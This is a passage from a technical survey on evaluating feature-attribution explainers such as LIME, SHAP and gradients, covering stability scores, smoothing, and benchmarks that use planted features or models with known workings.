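Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a score that much later work builds on. It is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, in the worst case within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|}{\|y-x\|}.$$

The "local Lipschitz score" is named after the Lipschitz condition. A function satisfies this condition with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. When a dataset consists of categories, slightly changing an input makes little sense, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let $y$ range only over real test examples close to $x$.

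Explanation sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues call max-sensitivity, is the local Lipschitz score without the division by distance, so it is at most that score times the radius. It stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit as $y$ gets closer to $x$.

Lower is better on both scores, but only up to a point, because a constant explanation scores zero despite being useless. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no single value is ideal and use their score only to compare explainers. Differences in scale can distort these comparisons, since halving every attribution halves both scores without changing which features look important. Yeh and colleagues therefore scale all explanations to the same length first.

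Most explainers scored poorly for stability in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, and model-agnostic ones did worse than those based on gradients. In one example, a ResNet classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. A search found an almost indistinguishable image with a probability of 0.7307 but a remarkably different gradient explanation. Each search could use up to 200 explanations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a lower maximum instability, so the comparison probably understated how unstable LIME and SHAP were.

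### Two correct explanations, one of them unstable

Take the model $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are about 0.014 apart.

| | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) | Size of change | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.414 | 100 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 0.014 | 1 |
| Constant explanation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

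The gradient is right at both points, even though it looks a hundred times less stable than SHAP. At (1.01, 1), a tiny increase in the first feature raises the output and a tiny increase in the second does nothing. At (1, 1.01), the effects are reversed. SHAP is also right, since it averages each feature's contribution over the two orders of adding the features, and those averages hardly change between the points. If the inputs were ten times closer together, the gradient's ratio would be 1,000, but the gradient would still change by 1.414.

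Akhavan Rahnama illustrates the blame problem for stability scores with an input near a decision boundary. Adding a little noise there can change the model's output a great deal, and the explanation may change with it. The explainer then gets a bad score, even though the cause is the model's violation of the Lipschitz condition around the input. This is a fair point about such models, but it doesn't apply to the larger-of-two model, which satisfies the condition everywhere with a constant of 1. That model's slope jumps even though its output doesn't, and the gradient measures the slope. The high ratio therefore comes from the test's assumption that nearby inputs should have similar explanations of every kind, not from a fault in the model or the explainer.

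### What a smooth model guarantees

Khan and colleagues worked out how stable SHAP must be if the model is smooth. They allow for models that are smooth in most places but not all. In their definition, a model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for two inputs drawn from the data and no more than $r$ apart,

$$P\bigl(|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

They define an explainer's astuteness in the same way, as the probability that the explanations of two such inputs differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. According to their theorem, SHAP's astuteness with $d$ features is at least $1-\beta$ for

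$$\lambda=2\,d^{1/p}L,$$

where $p$ is the type of distance ($p=2$ is ordinary straight-line distance) and $\beta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. The proof goes as follows:

1. SHAP's attribution for feature $i$ is a weighted average of $f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)$ over all sets $S$ of other features. Subtract the attribution at $x'$ from the one at $x$. Each set then contributes $[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})]-[f(x_S)-f(x'_S)]$.
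2. By the triangle inequality, the total is no larger than the weighted average of the two brackets' absolute values added together.
3. The weights add up to 1, so the total is at most twice the largest bracket, which has the form $|f(x_T)-f(x'_T)|$ for some set $T$.
4. The inputs $x_T$ and $x'_T$ have the same features set to zero, so they are no further apart than $x$ and $x'$. If the model is Lipschitz there, the bracket is at most $L\|x-x'\|$, and the attribution changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$.
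5. An explanation has $d$ attributions, and the length of a list of $d$ numbers is at most $d^{1/p}$ times its largest entry. This gives the factor $2\,d^{1/p}L$.

For the larger-of-two model, $L=1$ and $d=2$, so SHAP's explanations can change at most 2.83 times as fast as the input. In the table above, the ratio was 1. The guarantee was also loose in Khan and colleagues' experiments. For a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, SHAP's astuteness averaged 0.994 over a range of $\lambda$, while the theorem guaranteed only 0.553.

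Step 4 has a weakness because it applies an assumption about inputs from the data to inputs with features set to zero, which may be unlike anything in the data. Suppose all the data lie close to (1,1) and the model returns 1 for all of them. With the second feature at zero, the model returns 1 if the first feature is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. With the first feature at zero, it always returns 0. As the first feature rises from 0.99 to 1, SHAP's attribution jumps from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0). This change is about 71 times the change in the input, although the model's output is constant on the data.

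Khan and colleagues have a lemma for this step, which lets $\beta$ shrink to $\alpha$ when inputs containing exact zeros are very rare in the data. This example has no such inputs and $\alpha$ is 0, yet SHAP is unstable. The lemma's proof counts a masked input as a violation only if the original input was one, so it assumes that smoothness carries over to the masked inputs. The paper's bound for explainers that remove one feature at a time has no such condition, and the same example contradicts it. The theorem holds if the model is also smooth on the masked inputs. Otherwise the problem of unfamiliar inputs returns, because SHAP uses them even if the stability test does not.

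The theorem also works in only one direction. If exact SHAP values change faster than the bound allows, the model must be rougher than $L$ somewhere, perhaps only on masked inputs. But a rough model does not rule out a fault in the explainer. With two features and $L=1{,}000$, explanations can change about 2,800 times as fast as the input without exceeding the bound. The bound doesn't imply that they will change that fast, or that any particular change is correct. An explainer that returned random numbers would also be unstable on a rough model, but the roughness would not be the cause.

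Some explainers are unstable no matter how smooth the model is. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME's default version for tabular data, which sorts each feature's values into bins, gives identical explanations to any two inputs in the same bins. Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, and that instability clearly comes from the explainer.

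There is good experimental evidence that the model also affects how stable explanations are. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the same data with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. A stronger limit made the explanations from SHAP and two other explainers more stable. But the strong limit cut accuracy on test digits from 97.6% to 80.9%, while the weak limit cut it only to 96.9%.

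Limiting how fast a model's output changes does not limit how much its gradient can change, as the larger-of-two model shows. Yeh and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the model's curvature, meaning how fast its slope changes. Over a distance $r$, the gradient can change by at most $r$ times the largest curvature nearby. The larger-of-two model has a sharp corner, where the curvature is not finite, so the bound does not apply there.

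### Dividing by the change in the model

One way to allow for the model's contribution is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should vary between two inputs if the model treats them differently. They illustrate this with a small network whose internal activity differs greatly between some neighbouring inputs, even though it assigns them to the same class. Their scores have the form

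$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\Phi(f,x)-\Phi(f,x')}{\Phi(f,x)}\right\|}{\max(\Delta,\ \epsilon_{\min})},$$

where $x'$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class. The numerator is the relative change in each attribution, which makes explainers with different units comparable. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The three versions differ in $\Delta$:

- Relative input stability uses the relative change in the input.
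- Relative representation stability uses the relative change in the network's internal representation, such as the values in a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability uses the change in the output before its conversion to a probability.

Despite the names, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

The output version fails on the larger-of-two model. The output is 1.01 at both points, so $\Delta$ is zero and the arbitrary constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ replaces it. SHAP's attributions each change by about 2%, which makes the numerator 0.028. The score is then 280 with $\epsilon_{\min}=0.0001$ and 2.8 with $\epsilon_{\min}=0.01$. For the gradient, even the numerator is undefined, since one attribution starts at zero. The underlying problem is that a model can switch from one feature to another while its output stays the same, and a gradient that follows the switch then wrongly looks unstable.

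The representation version can detect such a switch, but its score depends on how the network computes its output. Suppose the first layer of one network passes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged, and later layers find the maximum. SHAP's score for the two points is then about 2. Another network could compute $x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ in its first layer, then add the difference to $x_2$ if it is positive. Between the two points, the difference goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a relative change of 200%, and SHAP's score falls to 0.014. Both networks return the same output for every positive input, and their SHAP explanations are identical. Someone studying a network's inner workings might accept this dependence, but it is awkward for judging a model-agnostic explainer.

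Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on data about credit, bail and income, using 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 inputs. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output versions of the stability measure, by 12.7% on average. Stability of this kind is weak evidence of faithfulness, because ordinary SmoothGrad did no better in ROAR than choosing pixels at random.

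Stability scores can also conflict. Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four datasets with two models each, and reported both astuteness and relative input stability. The same explainer ranked higher on both measures in five of the eight cases. The results may differ partly because astuteness measures how often explanations stay close, while relative input stability is based on the worst case.

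### When the explanation moves more than the model

Yeh and colleagues have a more useful result for assigning blame. They prove that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. Let $A$ be the largest average amount by which the explanation's predictions can shift when the input moves by at most $r$. Let $B$ be the most that the model's output can shift over the same distance, and let $B'$ be the same quantity for the perturbed inputs $x-I$. Then, as long as $A$ is larger than $B+B'$,

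$$\text{largest infidelity within } r\ \ge\ \left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2.$$

The proof compares two neighbouring inputs. If the predictions differ by $A$ between them, but the actual output changes can differ by at most $B+B'$, the two prediction errors must add up to at least $A-B-B'$, so at least one of them is half that or more.

In the larger-of-two model, for example, suppose the test subtracts 1 from the first feature, and each feature can move by at most 0.01. At (1.01, 1), the gradient predicts that the subtraction will lower the output by 1. At (1, 1.01), it predicts no change. So $A$ is 1, while $B$ and $B'$ are 0.01 each, and the infidelity must reach at least $0.49^2\approx0.24$ somewhere in the neighbourhood. It is 0.98 at (1.01, 1), where the output falls by only 0.01 because the second feature becomes the larger one.

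This shows only that the gradient predicts large changes badly. If the test subtracts 0.001 instead of 1, the gradient's predictions at the two points differ by only 0.001. That is less than the output itself can shift, so the theorem gives no lower bound. For a change this small, the gradient is exactly right at both points.

The theorem's condition on $B'$ requires the outputs to stay close after the tester removes or alters parts of both photographs, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not check that. The bull mastiff's probability barely moved between the two photographs, but this alone does not show that the gradient explanation is at fault. A network might reach nearly the same probability from different evidence, as Ju and colleagues' sentiment classifier did when a reworded review led it to select entirely different words. A tester can check for this by perturbing both inputs in the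 same way and comparing the outputs. If the outputs agree but the explanations imply different changes, at least one explanation is wrong about the model.

### Rerunning the explainer on one input

The simplest way to rule out the model as the cause of an unstable explanation is to rerun the explainer on the same model and input. LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the input on each run, so its explanation can change. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) include this test in LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating LIME, SHAP and similar methods, which they present in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*. They run the explainer 50 times, keep the top features from each run, and compare every pair of runs by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each keep four features and share three of them, they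 score 3/5. The average over all pairs is called the reiteration similarity.

They applied it to six types of classifier on four datasets, with 100 inputs for each combination. SHAP was slightly more consistent than LIME on average, but both were very inconsistent in some cases. On a dataset with ten features, SHAP gave the same explanation every time, because Kernel SHAP by default tries every subset of features when there are about 11 or fewer and samples subsets when there are more. On the same dataset, LIME was highly consistent only for linear and logistic classifiers.

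Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of a feature ranking is stable. They run an explainer 50 times on an input, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and measure how much the distributions overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if its top $k$ features are all clearly separated from one another. A user can then trust the order of those $k$ features and ignore the order of the rest. With random forests, SHAP hardly varied on two of the four datasets, and its $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every input. On the other two, its $k$ was at least as high for 74% and 96% of inputs.

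Variation between reruns must come from the explainer's randomness, since nothing else changes, but the size of its effect depends on the model. Amparore and colleagues found the lowest consistency with neural networks and support vector machines, and it tended to fall as they made the networks more complex, though not steadily. Ties between features can also lower stability scores. Suppose LIME may report only one feature for the larger-of-two model at (1,1). The two features are equally important, so which one it reports depends on sampling noise, and two runs will agree about half the time. Exact SHAP gives both features 1/2 on every run, but their distributions overlap completely, so $k$ is only 1. So $k$ can be low because the features really are equally important, even when the explainer has no randomness.

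Reruns also provide a baseline for the other stability tests. If LIME's attributions vary by 0.01 between runs on one input, comparing two inputs that are 0.001 apart gives a ratio of around 10 from sampling noise alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report how much LIME varied on unchanged inputs, so part of its poor result may have been noise that a larger sample would have reduced. However, the rerun test is easy to pass, since both the gradient and a constant explanation give the same result every time for the same input.

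### Smoothing an unstable explanation

The usual way to stabilize an explanation is to average the explanations of noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. This works for other explanations as well as gradients. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed explanation is no more sensitive than the original explanation is on average around the input. More surprisingly, they found that smoothing can also lower infidelity. The table gives some of their results before and after smoothing.

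| Explanation | Explanation sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients without the final multiplication, MNIST | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| Gradient times input, MNIST | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| Gradient times input, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| Guided backpropagation times input, ImageNet | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

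They write that smoothing improved both scores for every explainer and dataset, but the last two rows each contain a score that didn't change. On ImageNet, smoothing cut the sensitivity of guided backpropagation by more than half with no visible gain in faithfulness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient became somewhat more faithful but no more stable. So an improvement in one score doesn't reliably indicate an improvement in the other.

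Their theorem about infidelity explains when smoothing should help. The smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanation around the input. $C_1$ is small when the model's own output changes vary little from one nearby point to the next, compared with the explanation's errors. $C_2$ is small when those errors are positive at some points and negative at others, so that they cancel in the average. (The paper requires $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4.) Smoothing therefore helps when the explanation fluctuates around a good answer. If all the explanations nearby are wrong in the same direction, averaging them leaves the error in place.

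Both outcomes occur with the larger-of-two model. At (1.01, 1), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the first feature larger in about 53% of the copies, so the smoothed gradient is (0.53, 0.47). Between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), the smoothed gradient changes by 5.6 times the distance between the points, compared with 100 times for the unsmoothed gradient. The next table gives the infidelity for the three equally likely removals used in earlier examples.

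| Input | Gradient | Lightly smoothed (noise of 0.1) | Very heavily smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (3, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Light smoothing helps near the point where the features swap places and does no harm elsewhere. Very heavy smoothing gives roughly (1/2, 1/2) everywhere, including at (3, 1), where the first feature is far ahead. Yeh and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST when they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

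The right amount of smoothing also depends on what the user wants to explain. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of a different model, whose output is the average of the original model's outputs over those copies. This is ideal if the developer also uses the averaged model for predictions, which Yeh and colleagues mention as an option. Otherwise, the explanation describes a smoother model than the one in use. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note that common image networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, a dependence that smoothing can hide. They call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties researchers want from explanations, cites work in which averaging over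 a region drastically reduced faithfulness.

Smoothing helps more clearly when someone deliberately alters an input slightly to produce a misleading explanation. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) traces this weakness to the model's curvature and replaces the sharp corners in the network with rounded ones when computing the explanation. This recovered the original explanations from manipulated images in one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation, but that attack is much less effective.

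Another option is to change the model. On Yeh and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, SHAP's explanation sensitivity was 0.23, compared with 0.35 on the ordinary one. Changing the model doesn't help someone who has to explain the ordinary network, but the lower sensitivity is further evidence that some of the instability comes from the model.

Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, and the noise that matters differs from image to image. A developer looking for faults needs to see the noise, which a smoothed explanation might hide. Someone who wants to learn about the objects from the classifier needs to see the evidence it uses consistently across images, so an explanation more stable than the model may be better.

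## Tests with features planted in the training data

Unlike the tests so far, this one compares explanations with known correct answers, which experimenters get by making the data themselves. They choose a few features, write a rule that sets each label from those features alone, and fill the remaining features with noise. They then train a model on the data and check whether explanations of its predictions pick out the planted features. The model can be as complicated as they like, because the answers come from the rule. The drawback is that a faithful explanation can fail the test, because it describes the model, which may not have learned the rule.

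### Where the answers come from

In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Chen, Song and colleagues built four datasets that later studies have reused. Each input has ten features, nearly all drawn from a standard normal distribution. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) writes the probability of label 1 as $1/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ differs for each dataset.

| Dataset | $g$ | Planted features |
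|---|---|---|
| XOR | $x_1x_2$ | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}$ | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | Orange skin on features 2–5, or nonlinear additive on features 6–9 | 1 and the four in use |

In the XOR data, the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, so neither feature alone helps predict it. In the switch data, $x_1$ comes from one of two bell curves, centred at 3 and −3, and that curve determines which four features set the label.

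Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and scored six explainers by the median rank each gave the planted features. One of the six was the paper's own method, L2X, which trains a second network to select the features that are most informative about the model's output. All six were nearly perfect on orange skin. SHAP, DeepLift and L2X did best on XOR, and L2X did best on the other two datasets. The median is a lenient score because, with four planted features, ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 10 have the same median as a perfect 1, 2, 3 and 4.

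Akhavan Rahnama objects that the answer for orange skin is the same for every input. For an input such as (3, 0, 0, 0), the first feature accounts for the whole difference from a baseline of zero, yet the answer lists all four features. A second objection is that the two bell curves in the switch data overlap around zero, so all of features 2 to 9 could count as important there. This is true but affects few inputs, because with a standard deviation of 1, only about one value in 740 falls on the wrong side of zero.

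*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) presents SENECA, a family of generators that can give a different correct explanation for each input. According to Akhavan Rahnama, the version for tabular data starts from a formula that may include terms such as sines and cosines. It explains an input by taking the formula's derivative at the closest point on the decision boundary. If the formula is $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and the boundary is a circle of radius 2, the closest boundary point to the input (3, 4) is (1.2, 1.6), so the explanation is (2.4, 3.2). SHAP values for the same formula and input, with a baseline of (0, 0), are 9 and 16, which are also correct but divide up the output instead of measuring its slope.

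Guidotti's generators produce transparent classifiers, so there is no doubt about what the model does when one of these classifiers is explained directly. The teex software library uses the classifier to label artificial inputs, although its tutorial *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* says the method was not originally meant for generating data. If someone trains a new model on those labels, it may not use the same reasons as the old classifier, so those reasons may not be the right answer for explanations of the new model.

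By default, the generator in *OpenXAI* makes ten clusters of points with 20 features. Each cluster has its own random weights between −1 and 1 and its own mask, which includes each feature with probability 0.25. The label depends on the weighted sum of the features in the mask, and the mask is the correct explanation for every point in the cluster.

### What the network learned instead

A model can fit the data perfectly without using every feature the experimenters planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. All four objects were planted features, and the network classified both images correctly. It was still 100% accurate on versions of the images with only the edge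 objects, but its accuracy on versions with only the central objects was 50%, no better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the network ignored the centre completely is a little too strong. With two test images, 50% accuracy means that the network got one right, and images with half their content missing were unfamiliar to it. It might have used the central objects as weak supporting evidence that was not enough alone. But the experiment does show that the edge objects were sufficient, and an explainer that highlighted only those could have been right about the network and still received a lower score. The paper connects this to the "Rashomon effect", in which many equally accurate models use different information. Its remedy is to set a network's weights by hand.

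Chen and colleagues' datasets are larger than two training images but have the same weakness. The researchers wrote that they could "safely assume" from the network's error rate that it had captured the important features. In the nonlinear additive data, however, the first term of $g$ ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three usually add up to less than 10. By a rough calculation, a model that used only $x_1$ would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. If the trained network neglected the other three features, an explainer that ranked them low would be faithful but score badly. In the XOR data, the labels are so noisy that even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would be right only about 63% of the time, which makes it hard to tell from a mediocre model.

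*OpenXAI* tries to close the gap with a theorem. The main text states that "any accurate model" trained on its data will follow the planted explanation, but the theorem covers only the most accurate model possible. *T-Explainer* (2024), which used the generator to test a new explainer, trained two classifiers on 20-feature data, and both reached only 83.5% accuracy. Label noise may explain some of the shortfall, but the theorem doesn't apply to a model below the maximum possible accuracy.

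The theorem also assumes that the features are independent, which holds only within a cluster. By default, the first cluster is centred at 6 on the first feature, the second at 6 on the second feature, and so on, so a value near 6 on one of these features implies values near 0 on the others. An accurate model must identify an input's cluster before it can apply the right weights, and it may do so using features that the mask leaves out. In Akhavan Rahnama's plot of a trained network, for example, one cluster's mask excludes the horizontal feature, although the nearest decision boundary separates the classes along that feature.

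For very small problems, experimenters can train on every possible input, as *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) does with tasks built from logical AND, OR and XOR. A model with 100% accuracy on all the inputs gives the same labels as the rule everywhere, which removes the doubt about what it learned. More than one explanation can still be correct. When two inputs to an AND are off, either one is enough to make it return 0, so the benchmark accepts several answers. The method cannot go far beyond such tasks, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each added on/off feature.

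Researchers still use the simpler design. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a system that extracts logical rules from neural networks, uses 1,000 examples of a ten-feature XOR task and a variant with three relevant features. In both, the paper takes the important features from the rule that generated the labels.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check whether the network had learned this planted feature, they showed it the backgrounds without the animals. It chose the matching animal 97% of the time.

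They compared 15 explainers with two versions of the correct answer, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The first version gives equal credit to every part of the background and none to the animal. The second multiplies this by the explainer's own attribution for the background without the animal. Some of the results were:

| Explainer | Similarity to the even background | Similarity to the weighted background |
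|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are the two worst of the 15 on the first version and the two best on the second. The explanations and the network are the same in both versions, so the reversal must come from the choice of correct answer. The first version assumes that the network uses the whole sky evenly, which nobody checked. The second depends on the explainer being tested. An explainer that always highlighted the top left corner would get a nearly perfect score on the second version, as long as no animal was there.

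Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explainers had identified the background. They also showed 54 people predictions and attributions from various dog-breed classifiers and asked how strongly they would recommend the classifiers for sale, on a scale from 1 to 5. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both.

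The 97% proves only that the background was enough for the network, which may still have used the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. An explanation that gave some credit to the dog might therefore have been right. They add that cutting the dog out of an explanation leaves a dog-shaped hole, which reveals the answer much as ROAR's masks can.

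### Making accuracy depend on the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues solved part of this problem by weakening the original features. Their procedure for two classes is:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image can now expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$.
2. Alter the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the positive class only.
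3. Train a model. If its accuracy is well above the limit, it must be using the alteration.

With $r=0.5$, the original image is useless and the limit is 50%. A model could beat the limit by luck, but with 200 test images the chance of getting at least 190 right is less than one in $10^{43}$.

The correct answer must include every area that any of the alterations could have changed. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because the top is empty. An explanation that highlights the empty top would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the combined area. For an accurate model with $r=0.5$, they expected nearly 100%.

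Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers tested gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM (which uses activations from the network's last convolutional layer), LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP on these networks. None of the methods consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered area. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when that area covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random attributions.

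The explainers were often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence. LIME, for instance, can hide a watermark when it perturbs an image but cannot add one. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so more reliant on the alteration, only SHAP's attributions to watermarks rose consistently.

Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, so that the original image was partly or fully informative. They used the Shapley rule to divide accuracy between the altered area and the rest. A perfect model that could use only the original features would have accuracy $a$. Adding the alteration first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it second raises accuracy from $a$ to 1. The average gain is $\tfrac12[0.5+(1-a)]$, out of a total gain of 0.5, so the alteration's share is $1.5-a$. Since $a$ is at most $r$, the share must be at least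 $1.5-r$, or 70% when $r$ is 0.8. Many attributions fell below this bound, including some of SHAP's. But SHAP divides up the score for one prediction, whereas the bound comes from dividing accuracy over a whole dataset, so falling below it isn't necessarily an error.

In a text version of the test, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Its attention weights set how much each position in the text contributes to its summary of the review. Articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, although they made up 7.9% of the words. The model mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies the weights, so a high weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" in front of it. That would explain the result, but it would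 also make the weights a poor guide to which words matter.

In a further experiment, only the articles in one half of each review correlated with the label. Those in the other half were decoys, all "a" or all "the" at random. Zhou and colleagues tested two-stage models, which, like Ju and colleagues' sentiment classifier, classify a review using only the words they select. These models picked out articles very well, but one type often missed informative articles and selected decoys instead.

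### What high accuracy leaves open

Accuracy above the limit proves that a network uses the altered area, but doesn't show which part it uses. A network may recognise a watermark from one letter, or a square from its corners. Zhou and colleagues' score doesn't penalise an explainer for highlighting a letter the network doesn't use, because it counts the whole area as correct.

Accuracy also depends only on the predicted label, whereas explainers describe the score behind it. Suppose a network's score for the positive class is $0.1+0.6w+0.2b$, where $w$ is 1 if there is a watermark and $b$ is 1 if the bird has a dark cap. With a watermark the score is 0.7 or 0.9, and without one it is 0.1 or 0.3. If the network predicts the positive class whenever the score exceeds 0.5, its accuracy is 100%, even if the cap has nothing to do with the label. For a capped bird with a watermark, the correct SHAP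 attribution against a baseline of (0, 0) is (0.6, 0.2), so the watermark gets 75% of the total. Training makes such a network less likely, since the cap doesn't help predict the labels, but a network that has partly memorised its training images could behave like this. Some of the gap between SHAP's 69% and the expected 100% may therefore reflect what the network does rather than an error in SHAP.

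High scores can also be misleading. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, five explainers highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. Such an explainer would score well on Zhou and colleagues' watermark test without detecting whether the network relied on the watermark. Ruling this out requires a control, such as the decoy articles or a second network trained with an uninformative watermark.

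A more direct check is to remove the planted feature from a test image and measure how the trained network's output changes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses this change as the correct answer for each feature, whether or not the network is accurate or learned the intended rule. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The dataset's training images include birds with parts missing, so removing a wing does not create an unfamiliar input.

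All six explainers did poorly on black silhouettes of the birds. Their explanations scored between 0.29 and 0.38 for similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME and SHAP were much better than the others at separating the bird from the background, but not at identifying the parts that mattered.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also made a table of data with three features, each of which takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They took the correct answer to be the change in output when a feature drops by one step. The gradient scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients, 0.60 for SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. The gradient's high score is expected, because the change over such a small step is almost the gradient by definition. SHAP and integrated gradients compared each input with a baseline of zero, so their low scores don't show that they were wrong about the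 network.

The answers for the silhouettes come from removing one part at a time, so they have the same weakness as single deletions in the larger-of-two model. If a network can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail, the benchmark gives both parts zero importance.

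## Tests on models whose workings are known

Experimenters who plant features in training data still have to check whether the model uses them. They can avoid this step by explaining a model whose formula already shows how it uses each feature. Akhavan Rahnama favours this approach because the correct answer comes from the model itself, so nobody can blame a wrong explanation on the model having learned something unexpected. However, experimenters must still choose which numbers in the formula to treat as the correct attribution, and different choices can give the same explanation very different scores.

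### Reading contributions from a logistic regression

A linear regression adds up an intercept $w_0$ and one term $w_jx_j$ per feature. A logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions, converts such a sum into a probability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j.$$

The probability itself isn't a sum of separate contributions. But the probability of the other class is $1-P=e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})$, so the odds, $P/(1-P)$, equal $e^z$. Taking logarithms gives

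$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=w_0+\sum_j w_jx_j.$$

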